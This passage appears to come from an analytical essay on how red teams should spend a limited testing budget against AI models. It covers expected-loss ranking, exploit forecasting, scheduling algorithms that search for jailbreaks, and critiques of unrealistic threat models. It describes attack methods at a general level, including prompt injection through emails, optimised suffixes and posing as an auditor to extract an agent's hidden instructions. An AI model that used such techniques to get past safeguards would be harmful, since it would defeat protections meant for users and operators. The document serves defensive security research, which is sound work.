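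The table's figures apply only if the variants are independent. If the second variant is the first with a few words changed, the team learns almost nothing from its failure, and the chance of a weakness stays near 15%. Automated attackers tend to produce such near-copies. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained an attacking model over repeated rounds and measured how much its prompts for the same goal differed. By round 12 the spread had fallen by 37% to 39% in all three runs, and the attacker had moved towards hypothetical framing. The success rate was above its starting level, so a team that watched only that rate would have thought the later rounds were going well. Part of the decline in spread came from changes in prompt length, and the experiment ended once the spread had fallen far enough, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

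Other configurations of an attack can succeed on requests that the best single configuration misses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this in two attack families, one in which a model keeps rewriting the prompt and one that teaches the target a made-up code. A developer who blocks only the reported variant may therefore leave the target open to others in the same family. After a fix, the team should test with variants that differ from the one that prompted it.

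Results from other models can supply a reasonable starting estimate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how often they worked on each of a set of models, then compared the rankings. After correcting for noise, the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.98 for identically trained twins, 0.74 for other models that shared a training recipe, and 0.71 for models with different recipes. Some individual prompts worked on one twin and not the other, but these were small shifts across a cut-off. At a correlation of 0.71, many templates will change places from one model's ranking to another's.

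*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs of models from a set of 20 open-weight models. An attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two represented text more similarly internally. When a team moves its product to a new version of the same model, it can probably test attacks in the same order as before. After a switch to an unrelated model, it should retest more of the attacks that used to fail.

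Test results also become less reliable with age. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the agent's performance drifted even between releases. After about five weeks, the uncertainty from that drift was as large as the biggest change any release had made. The estimate is imprecise, and it concerns the quality of job interviews, not resistance to attack. But the causes they suggest, including unannounced updates by the model's supplier, apply to a refund agent too, so a clean result from the spring is weak evidence about the agent in the autumn.

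### Forecasting which software flaws attackers will use

Ordinary software security has a public forecast that helps estimate N. The field's older scoring system, CVSS, rates the severity of a known flaw from 0 to 10. CVSS "should not be used alone to assess risk", according to its documentation, as quoted by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. Severity is closer to L than to N, and high scores are common. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a rule of fixing everything that scores 7 or more can require a firm to act on over half of all published flaws.

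EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is a statistical model that uses past attacks to estimate how likely it is that someone will observe attackers exploiting a given flaw in the next 30 days. Version 5, which Empirical Security announced for release on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. It scored 0.633 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the others, up from 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security, which maintains the model, ran this evaluation itself, but the model's estimates are public and anyone can compare them with later attacks.

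The company also improved the model's calibration. A forecast is well calibrated if attackers go on to exploit about 10% of the flaws that it rates at 10%. A ranking can be useful without good calibration, but an expected loss can't, because it is calculated by multiplying the probability of exploitation by the damage that would result.

In April 2026 Anthropic advised security teams to patch flaws attackers are already known to exploit, then use EPSS to prioritise the rest. An O'Reilly article welcomes the advice but points out that EPSS is a global model. It doesn't account for whether a firm's vulnerable program faces the internet or sits on an internal system that accepts input from one account, which may greatly change the danger to the firm. A high score means that someone somewhere will probably exploit the flaw, so the firm still has to work out its own N, p and L.

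Official practice in the US has moved in the same direction. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a federal directive replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with SSVC, a framework that produces a decision instead of a score. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, shows how to use EPSS as one input to such decisions.

### The missing forecast for attacks on AI

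EPSS appears to have no public equivalent for attacks on AI systems. A November 2026 review, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, covers using language models to predict and rank software flaws but excludes studies that deal only with prompt injection and jailbreaks. The public scoring systems for AI mostly measure severity.

Early attempts to rank attacks borrowed from ordinary security. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied four existing systems, including CVSS and SSVC, to 56 attacks on language models. Three AI models scored the attacks, and the researchers reviewed the scores, which barely distinguished one type of attack from another. The researchers averaged the three models' answers for each factor and rounded to the nearest unit, which may have hidden real differences. Even so, a team could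 hardly have used the results to choose between tests.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It adds up scores on four axes:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it

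Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score on the first axis depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

The last two axes affect N, because people are more likely to use an attack that is easy to find and easy to run. But they describe how many people could use the jailbreak, and the scale doesn't estimate how many will. It also gives the jailbreak the same rating whatever product it is used on. Resilient Cyber objects that the same technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's live systems.

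OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, at version 0.8 in mid-2026, focuses more on the product. According to Spektion, a security vendor, it combines a software flaw's CVSS score with a score for the risks of AI agents, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing defences. This suits flaws that have an official entry and a CVSS score, but a newly worded jailbreak usually doesn't have these.

OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications comes closer to using field data. According to Respan, the project collected 7,714 real incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. The incident data determines a quarter of the ranking, and a vote by practitioners determines the rest. Prompt injection stayed in first place. The list can help a red team decide which broad risks to consider, but it can't help them choose between two injections.

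An AI version of EPSS would need data that hardly anyone publishes. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 flaws every month. Each flaw has a public identifier, so analysts can match sightings across different companies' records. Jailbreaks have no such identifiers, and an attacker can reword one in seconds, so a forecast would probably have to cover families or templates of jailbreaks rather than individual prompts.

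A company could start with its own logs, sorting the attacks it detects into families, forecasting how many of each it will see in the next 30 days, and then comparing the forecasts with the actual counts. This would leave out attacks it fails to detect, but the shop in the example would soon learn whether 300 injected emails a year was a reasonable guess.

### Are guessed numbers worse than none?

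An expected loss of $100,000 can look like a measurement even though it is the product of three guesses, including the guess that ten persistent fraudsters will turn up next year. This is a fair criticism of a table that gives only one figure for each attack. The remedy is to vary the guesses and see which decisions change.

The order of the attacks depends only on how the values of N compare with one another, so if the team has underestimated them all by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Changing one at a time is more informative. Here is the expected loss per day of building with N at a tenth of the original guess and at ten times the guess:

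| Attack | N ÷ 10 | Original N | N × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain persuasion | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Copied email injection | $1,500 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Optimised suffix | $16 | $160 | $1,600 |
| Persistent human | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |

The order of the top two could easily change, since persistent fraudsters would overtake the email injection if there were 13 of them instead of ten. The suffix is more firmly last. With the other figures unchanged, it would overtake plain persuasion only if there were more than 25 attempts a year, rather than the two originally guessed.

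The decision about testing the persistent human can be checked in the same way. Keep the 30% chance of a weakness, the $40,000 fix, and the eight-day test that costs $12,000 and catches 80% of weaknesses, and let the number of campaigns vary:

- With nine or fewer campaigns a year, the shop should neither test nor fix.
- With 10 to 30, it should test.
- With more than 30, it should fix the agent without testing, because a missed weakness would cost too much.

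The team's guess of ten campaigns a year is barely within the range where the test is worth its cost. The decision is also sensitive to the 30% estimate for the chance of a weakness, because at ten campaigns a year the test is worth its cost only if that chance is between about 25% and 54%.

The team only needs to know which of the three ranges N falls in. Before committing eight days to the test, someone could spend an afternoon reading the shop's records of refund fraud from before it had an AI agent. If they find three such campaigns a year, the test can probably wait, but if they find twenty, it should go ahead.

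A team that refuses to write down its estimates still relies on implicit ones. If it spends its first ten days on the optimised suffix because of the high success rate, then given the other figures in the table, it is acting as though it expected about 190 such attacks a year, a number few people would defend if they saw it written down.

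## Algorithms that spend a fixed test budget

As test results change a team's estimates, its initial ranking goes out of date. Several research groups have written algorithms that revise the order automatically, which differ mostly in their criteria for a good result.

### Five attempts per request

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, the October 2026 benchmark with the library of 30 attacks, poses a simple version of the problem. A scheduling program receives a forbidden request, a target model and a defence setting. It orders the 30 attacks and runs them one at a time until one succeeds or it has made K attempts. The aim is to maximise the chance that an attack succeeds within K attempts. The main results use K = 5.

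The program can draw on three signals:

- Past success rates: how often each attack worked on 50 requests from a different test set.
- A language model's judgement of fit: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reads descriptions of the attacks and the target, then ranks all 30 attacks for the request at hand.
- Feedback: which attacks worked on earlier requests in the same setting.

The simplest of the four policies sorts attacks by their past success rates. Model-guided sorting combines those rates with GPT-4o's judgement, and Thompson sampling combines them with feedback. The fourth policy uses all three signals.

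Sorting attacks by past success rate has a weakness even when the rates are accurate, because the best attacks may all work on the same requests. Suppose attack A works on 60 requests out of 100 and attack B works on 55, including 50 that A also works on. Attack C works on only 30, but A fails on 20 of them. With two attempts per request, A and B together succeed on 65 requests, while A and C succeed on 80. GPT-4o is therefore instructed to avoid putting near-duplicates at the top.

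The rates may also mislead if they come from different papers, since *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the evaluation procedure could move an attack family from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

### How Thompson sampling learns

Thompson sampling is a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each attack, the program keeps a Beta distribution, which is a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). The benchmark starts them at

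α = 5 × past success rate + 1

β = 5 × (1 − past success rate) + 1

The 5 gives the past rate the same weight as five attempts. Adding 1 to each number keeps the program from initially treating an attack as certain to work or certain to fail.

An attack with a past success rate of 0.6 starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. After two failures, the attack is at Beta(4, 5), with a mean of 0.44.

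Before each request, the program draws a random success rate from each attack's distribution and ranks the attacks by their draws. An attack at Beta(4, 5) ranks above one at Beta(4, 3) about 30% of the time, so two unlucky failures don't rule it out. As results build up, the distributions narrow and the draws vary less.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) illustrates the risk of abandoning an attack strategy too soon. Its team entered a red-teaming competition that limited the number of interactions, and compared four ways of allocating attacks against a small Llama model. Thompson sampling and two other methods each tried one strategy 27 to 36 times, and it succeeded 81% to 83% of the time. The fourth method, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the option with the best record so far and otherwise picks at random. It tried the same strategy only seven times, with four successes. Early bad luck may have made the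 strategy look worse than it was, so that epsilon-greedy rarely chose it.

### Results on GPT-5.2

The table shows how often each policy succeeded within five attempts against GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. LlamaGuard is a filter from Meta that detects harmful text.

| Policy | No added defence | Behind LlamaGuard | No added defence, no past rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by past success | 77% | 19% | 19% |
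| Model-guided sort | 79% | 28% | 55% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 25.4% | 64% |
| All three signals | 79.8% | 34.6% | 61% |

With past rates and no added defence, the best and worst policies differ by less than three requests in a hundred. Changing only the order of the requests moved Thompson sampling's results by two to eight points across the settings tested.

Without past success rates, attacks can only be sorted randomly, and five attacks picked at random from the 30 succeeded on only 19% of requests. Thompson sampling also started without past rates but reached 64% by learning from the requests it had already tried. A team with a new library can apparently compensate for much of the missing history by learning from results as it tests.

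The 19% success rate with LlamaGuard in place has a different cause. The program's past success rates came from tests without the filter, and the filter changed which attacks work. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Sorting by past success worked on 19% of requests after three attempts, and the fourth and fifth added nothing. Using all three signals raised this to 34.6%, which is still low. The other 65.4% of requests aren't necessarily safe, because the program tried only five of the 30 attacks on each.

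Against a defence that tries to reconstruct the user's real request, using all three signals mostly helped attacks succeed in fewer attempts. It raised the success rate on the first attempt from 12% to 39%, but the success rate within five attempts only from 62% to 67%.

Exploring does worse than following the old ranking of attacks when that ranking is right. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trying attacks in order of past success worked on the first attempt for 92% of requests, compared with 86.2% for Thompson sampling.

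The policy with all three signals gives feedback little weight. The attack GPT-4o ranks first gets 30 points, the second gets 29, and so on down to 1. The program then adds the natural logarithm of (1 + successes) ÷ (1 + failures). An attack that has failed 19 times without a success loses about three points, so it drops about three places. The low weight makes the policy less sensitive to the order of the requests, but also slow to abandon an attack that GPT-4o ranked too high. That may be why Thompson sampling did slightly better without past rates.

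### What the scheduling itself costs

Better ordering saves attack attempts, but asking a language model for advice uses tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. On GPT-5.2 without added defences, sorting by past success used 3,535 tokens per request to run the attacks, and the policy with all three signals used 2,446. That saved 1,089 tokens, but GPT-4o's ranking used 11,885. About 90% of its input was text repeated from one request to the next, which providers can store and charge less for. Even without that text, the ranking would use about 1,200 tokens, more than it saved. Thompson sampling used 2,426 tokens to run its attacks and none for scheduling.

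The advice can still lower the cost per successful request on a harder target. The figures below assume that all tokens cost the same, except repeated ones, which cost a tenth as much. Without added defences, the policy with all three signals costs the equivalent of about 5,900 tokens per successful request, compared with about 3,100 for Thompson sampling. Behind LlamaGuard, the policy is cheaper, at roughly 37,600 tokens compared with 45,500 for Thompson sampling. These figures leave out the cost of people's time. Including it would favour whichever method gives them fewer doubtful results to check.

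### Starting lightly and stopping early

In the benchmark, the order of attacks is fixed for each request, so a refusal can affect later requests but not the next attempt at the same one. A human tester would read the refusal and try a different approach. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Chinese company Tencent that works more like a human tester. One program sends messages to the agent under test and chooses each new message based on the agent's replies.

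Three rules limit the number of messages. If the agent lacks the ability an attack needs, the program sends at most one light probe. If the agent has the ability, the program starts with a direct, harmless-looking request and moves to disguised requests, then to open jailbreaks, only when the agent refuses. Once the program confirms one finding of a given type, it stops looking for more of that type.

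On the refund agent, the program might first learn that the agent can read emails but can't run code. It would send one probe about running code and move on. To get the agent's hidden instructions, it would ask for them plainly, then pose as an auditor if the agent refused. Once it had them, it would stop asking.

A stop rule, which ends testing at the first success, saves the most probes when the target is weak. Suppose the team has planned 40 probes of one type. If each has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the program sends about five on average and saves the other 35. If each has a 1% chance, it sends about 33 on average and saves only about seven.

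The drawback is that the team learns little about the weakness beyond its existence. One success in five tries could come from an attack that works 5% of the time or one that works 60% of the time. There may also be a second way to get the same result, or a worse version of the same problem. For example, an agent that revealed one customer's order might also reveal every customer's orders.

A false alarm does more damage under a stop rule because it ends the search before the program has found anything. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by planting markers. For example, to test whether an agent can be made to fetch a forbidden web address, the program points the agent to a page containing a known code and counts a success only if the code appears in the agent's reply.

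Stopping also distorts the success rates that a scheduler learns from. Take attacks A and B from the earlier example. B works on 55 requests out of 100, but if the program always tries A first and stops if A succeeds, it only tries B on the 40 requests that A failed on. B succeeds on five of them, so its recorded rate is 12.5%. That is the right rate for deciding what to try after A, but it understates what an attacker who starts with B could do. A team that wants to reuse its results should occasionally run the attacks in random order without stopping.

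### Rewarding attacks for being different

Some algorithms write new attacks instead of choosing from a library. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model writes prompts and gets a reward when the target gives a bad answer. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that this becomes repetitive because once the attacking model finds a few prompts that work, training makes it more likely to write them again, and nothing rewards it for finding others.

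Their remedy is to add rewards for novelty. In simplified form, the attacking model is trained to maximise

badness of the answer + novelty of the prompt + randomness − departure from natural text

A prompt scores lower on novelty the more its wording and meaning overlap with earlier prompts. In a test where GPT-2 continued film reviews, the method drew about as many toxic answers as ordinary reinforcement learning but used more varied prompts. Against models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic answers, and its prompts were again more varied.

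*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* gives a recent example of the problem. Its attacker was rewarded only for success, and the share of its successes that used hypothetical framing rose from none before training to 63% in the last three rounds of attacks.

Rainbow Teaming, another method from 2024, keeps attacks apart by storing them in a grid. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, which gives 100 cells with room for one prompt each. At every step:

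1. The program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's harm and style.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares the answer with the one that the cell's existing prompt produced, and the program keeps the prompt with the more harmful answer.

So a good attack in one cell can become the starting point for another. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. A long search selected these prompts, so that figure can't be used as the success rate of an ordinary attempt.

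*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grid to train the attacking models themselves. The grid has 154 cells, covering 14 categories of harm and 11 styles, and the styles are divided among four attacking models so that each can specialise. They argue that earlier novelty rewards measured the wrong thing, since two prompts can share few words and still use the same trick. Their method filled about 28% more of the grid than the best earlier methods, and its total score was about 26% higher.

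A grid only protects against the kinds of repetition its designers thought of. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) instead varies who is asking, using personas that include expert red teamers and ordinary users. This could find attacks that fit none of the 11 styles, though a team would still have to find out how many people like these personas use its product.

Larger search spaces call for a mixture of these ideas. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) builds attacks by combining a request with two tactics, which gives more than eight trillion combinations. Its program picks 500 at random and uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose one of them. If that combination succeeds, the program can't reuse it, so it has to apply what it has learned to similar ones.

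### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Sometimes a team uses its whole test budget without a single successful attack. A weak attack could still succeed after release, when far more people will be trying it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that risk from a small sample.

One method measures, for each test prompt, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer on a single try, which may be one in a million. It then tracks how the highest of these chances grows with the number of prompts. If p is the highest chance among n prompts, the method assumes that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold.

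Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has gone from 6 to 4, a fall of one-third. Another third takes it to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, and another to 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast is that the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts will work about 1.7% of the time. (The actual method fits a line to the ten highest chances, which is less sensitive to a single odd prompt.)

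Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer.

They also used the forecasts to decide how a red team should spend its budget. The team could have its attacks written by Claude 3.5 Haiku or by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in their scenarios cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecast picked the model that would produce the single most effective prompt within the budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. This advantage is modest, but the forecast was right 79% of the time when the two models' best prompts differed in effectiveness by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice would matter most.

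Measuring such small chances by repetition takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a tenth to a twentieth as many. It alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then divides the count for each one by how many times likelier the altered model was to give it than the original. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000 tries, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a success. In 500 samples, about 250 occurrences add up to 0.05 successes, which gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside team testing a closed product can't use it.

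Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase each forbidden request 25 times, without trying to disguise it. One request produced a harmful answer from a Qwen model about once in 5,000 tries, but its most dangerous paraphrase did so 45% of the time. A very low measured rate for one wording is therefore not a good reason to drop a request.

Both methods' forecasts apply only to prompts like the ones they sampled. People who change their prompts in response to refusals can succeed more often than forecast.

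### What the scores leave out

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. None of the algorithms above maximises a similar measure. The October scheduler counts a success on any of its 100 requests equally, regardless of how much damage the answer could do or how many people would use the attack.

Wang and colleagues' grid score adds up the harmfulness scores of the prompts in all 154 cells. "Uncommon dialects" and "straightforward request" each have 14 cells, although far more people presumably ask straightforwardly. The harmfulness score is the filter's confidence that an answer is unsafe, so a crude insult that is certainly unsafe can score higher than weapons advice that the filter flags with less confidence.

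Rainbow Teaming compares how harmful two answers are, but only within a cell, so it never ranks fraud against insults. Forecasting comes closer to including likelihood because it uses the expected number of prompts, but the developer has to supply that number. The forecast also gives only the chance of a bad answer, without measuring how much harm the answer would do.

Equal weights are reasonable for some purposes, such as generating training data. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a model on their prompts, and it resisted attacks it hadn't seen before. For training, a wide range of examples is probably more useful than a set that matches what today's attackers do. But when a team is deciding what to fix before a release, an algorithm that fills empty cells may spend most of the budget on attacks that hardly anyone will try.

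### Adding expected loss to the schedule

Thompson sampling needs only a small change to take expected loss into account. The program still draws a success rate for each attack, but sorts by

drawn success rate × attempts per year × loss per success ÷ cost of running the test

In the refund example, the shop expected 300 injected emails a year at $2,000 per success, so the email's success rate has a weight of $600,000. The optimised suffix, with two expected attempts a year, has a weight of $4,000. Suppose both attacks cost the same to run, and the program draws success rates of 4% for the email and 45% for the suffix. Ordinary Thompson sampling would try the suffix first because its drawn rate is higher, but the weighted version multiplies each rate by its weight and tries the email first, since it gets $24,000 for the email and $1,800 for the suffix.

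The starting values would have to change too. With the benchmark's settings, an attack with a past success rate of 5% starts with a mean of 18%. This may do little harm when the program only ranks attacks, but when the mean is multiplied by $600,000, the expected loss comes out as $107,000 instead of $30,000. A team that uses the weights should start from a distribution such as Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5% and counts as much as 20 earlier attempts.

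Weighting also makes the program keep testing an attack through many failures. Starting from Beta(1, 19), the injected email would have to fail about 355 times in a row before its average expected loss fell to the suffix's $1,600. More testing would stop being useful long before that, because the fix costs $5,000 and is no longer worth buying after about 100 straight failures, when the expected loss falls to that amount. The program therefore needs a second rule that drops an attack when no likely result would change what the shop does. A confirmed success would normally trigger that rule too, until there is a fix to test.

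The same weights would work in a grid. The program would weight each cell's score by the attempts and losses the team expects there, and run more steps on weak cells with large weights. It could still try the others occasionally, since a prompt from an unlikely cell may be a useful starting point for a likely one.

The largest numbers in these weights are guesses, and a program that treats them as facts would almost never test the suffix. The program could instead draw the number of attempts from a range, just as it draws the success rate. If the team thinks there could be anywhere from 0 to 400 suffix attacks a year, a high draw will sometimes put the suffix ahead of the email. The less sure the team is that nobody will use the suffix, the more often the program would test it.

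## The evidence that red teams neglect likely attackers

The search algorithms reward an attack for working or for being different from others, no matter how few people would use it. Critics similarly argue that AI red teams in general focus on new ways of making a model misbehave, while a real attacker would take the easiest route through the whole system, which may hardly involve the model.

### Three complaints in one

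The charge combines three complaints, and a team can deserve one of them without the others. For the shop's refund agent, they would look like this:

- Too much novelty: the team spends two weeks inventing a cipher that tricks the agent, although the story about the broken whisk still works.
- Too much focus on the model: the team tests only what people can type to the agent, although anyone can read other customers' orders by changing a number in the shop's web address.
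- No stated attacker: the team reports that 40% of its attacks succeeded, but not who would try them or how long that person would keep trying.

The remedies differ too. A team that overvalues novelty should rerun old attacks before inventing new ones. A team that looks only at the model needs a colleague who knows web security. A team that hasn't specified an attacker needs to think about who that would be and write a paragraph describing them.

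### The knocked-over stop sign

All three complaints are older than chatbots. In the 2010s, researchers found that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make an image-recognition model mislabel it. Dozens of papers then proposed defences, usually citing security as the reason.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the rules these papers set for the attacker. In well over fifty of them, the attacker receives a picture chosen at random and may alter it only within a limit. If δ is the alteration and ε the limit, a model's weakness is

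share of pictures the model mislabels after the most damaging δ with size(δ) ≤ ε

The usual measures of how much a picture has changed compare it with the original pixel by pixel, so they are a poor match for what people see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change, though hardly anyone would notice it.

The bigger problem was that when Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, they found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the video, but viewers want the stream and will put up with an obvious crop. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

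Many papers justified their work with a story about an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier than altering it, requires no expertise, and works in any light, while the altered sign may not fool an actual car. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked, for each story, whether an attacker with that goal would choose the method described over one that involves no machine learning.

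The easiest attack on the model can be too weak to get past the system around it. One paper presented glasses that fooled a face-recognition checkpoint. If the checkpoint also has a guard, an intruder would do better with a disguise that fools both the camera and the guard.

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that research should anticipate future threats, and that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying tiny alterations. But they wanted at least one believable example for each set of rules. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard rules applied to deployed systems.

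### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many of the attacks in this research use gradients. A gradient shows how to change each part of an input to push the model's answer in a chosen direction, and computing one usually requires full access to the model. A gradient-based search produced the optimised suffix in the refund example.

At a research seminar in July 2022, Grosse presented a survey of people who work with machine learning in industry, and several industry guests remarked that "real attackers guess". To check this, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for their 2023 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

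*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* uses data from a security company's detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, most of which looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and published 100 evasive pages on the paper's website. The phishers had used tricks that are decades old. They had cropped, masked or stretched company logos, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

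This is good evidence that simple tricks cause problems for a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If the detector had confidently classified a phishing page as harmless, the researchers would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

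Their literature review supports the complaint about neglected attackers more directly. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none counted anyone's working time. Papers usually measured the effort an attack takes by the number of times the attacker has to query the model.

A 2021 contest shows how ranking attacks by number of queries can mislead. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. The winners may have started late, so the dates don't prove that they worked longer. But a criminal who wants a page online quickly might well prefer the third-place method, even though it took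 more queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, where a message must get past several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. Suppose a message gets past the deep-learning model 40% of the time and, independently, past all the other layers together 10% of the time. It then reaches people 4% of the time. A team that tests the model alone would report a success rate ten times too high and could miss a weakness in another layer.

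Grosse's later paper, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), surveyed practitioners about the threat models that researchers use. Later technical papers mostly accept the point about gradients but disagree over how much it matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Outsiders can't see inside such a detector, and its designers never meant them to query it.

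*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) partly defends research on gradient attacks. An attacker without gradients could do much the same search, less efficiently, by making random changes to a malicious file and keeping the ones that help. The gradient attack would then approximate what a patient attacker could do. This is plausible, but the paper assumes such an attacker exists and doesn't show it.

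Trial-and-error attacks also tend to succeed more often in papers than in practice. Researchers had reported fooling image-recognition models more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries and no inside access. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on real cloud services were less effective, and attributes the earlier figures to several common mistakes.

For language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than optimised suffixes. The difficulty of computing a suffix can't fully explain this, because pasting in someone else's suffix takes no more skill than pasting in a handwritten jailbreak. People may have found that handwritten jailbreaks work well enough, as the false pretexts in Google's misuse reports did.

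### 99 papers on AI and 69 on ordinary systems

The broadest comparison of AI red teaming with its older counterpart comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, sorted 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming by the stages of an engagement that each one reports. None of the AI papers reported any of these four:

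- Pre-engagement: agreeing with the owner on the goals, the limits and the attacker to imitate.
- Scanning: finding out what software and services the target runs.
- Vulnerability analysis: working out which of them are weak.
- Cyber exploitation: attacking the ordinary software.

Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component. None of the cybersecurity papers did, but they covered more of the stages.

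The papers come from a systematic review that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published earlier in 2025, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* Six of the seven people who wrote the comparison also wrote the review, so the two count as one piece of evidence. A blog post by the security company Adversa AI, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, gives more of the review's counts. It reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct attacks through the prompt. About 5% examined the databases from which a model retrieves documents, 1% examined training data, and none examined the infrastructure that runs the model. These second-hand figures need some caution, because the post also gives the share of jailbreaking as 85%, with no explanation of the difference.

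The comparison strongly supports the complaint about focusing on the model. It gives some support to the complaint about missing attackers, because a team would normally decide which attackers to imitate during pre-engagement. It provides almost no evidence about novelty, because a count of stages can't show whether an attack was new. For that complaint, Sinha and colleagues rely on critics who accuse jailbreak researchers of chasing small gains in attack success rate and ignoring whether a web search would turn up the same harmful information.

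The list of stages also comes from cybersecurity, which makes the comparison unfair to some papers. Researchers who introduce a jailbreak for a downloadable model have no owner to negotiate with and no network to scan, so even a good paper will miss those stages. The zeros are more worrying for papers about finished products.

Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams define an explicit attacker and stick to that definition. Teams should build attacker profiles from threat intelligence and the system's own records, and update them often. They should then prioritize weaknesses by the size of the risk and the likelihood that someone will exploit them. This is close to ranking by expected loss, and it also lacks public forecasts to draw on. Sinha and colleagues also praise cybersecurity teams for removing easy flaws before looking for complex ones, since attackers tend to try the easy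 ones first.

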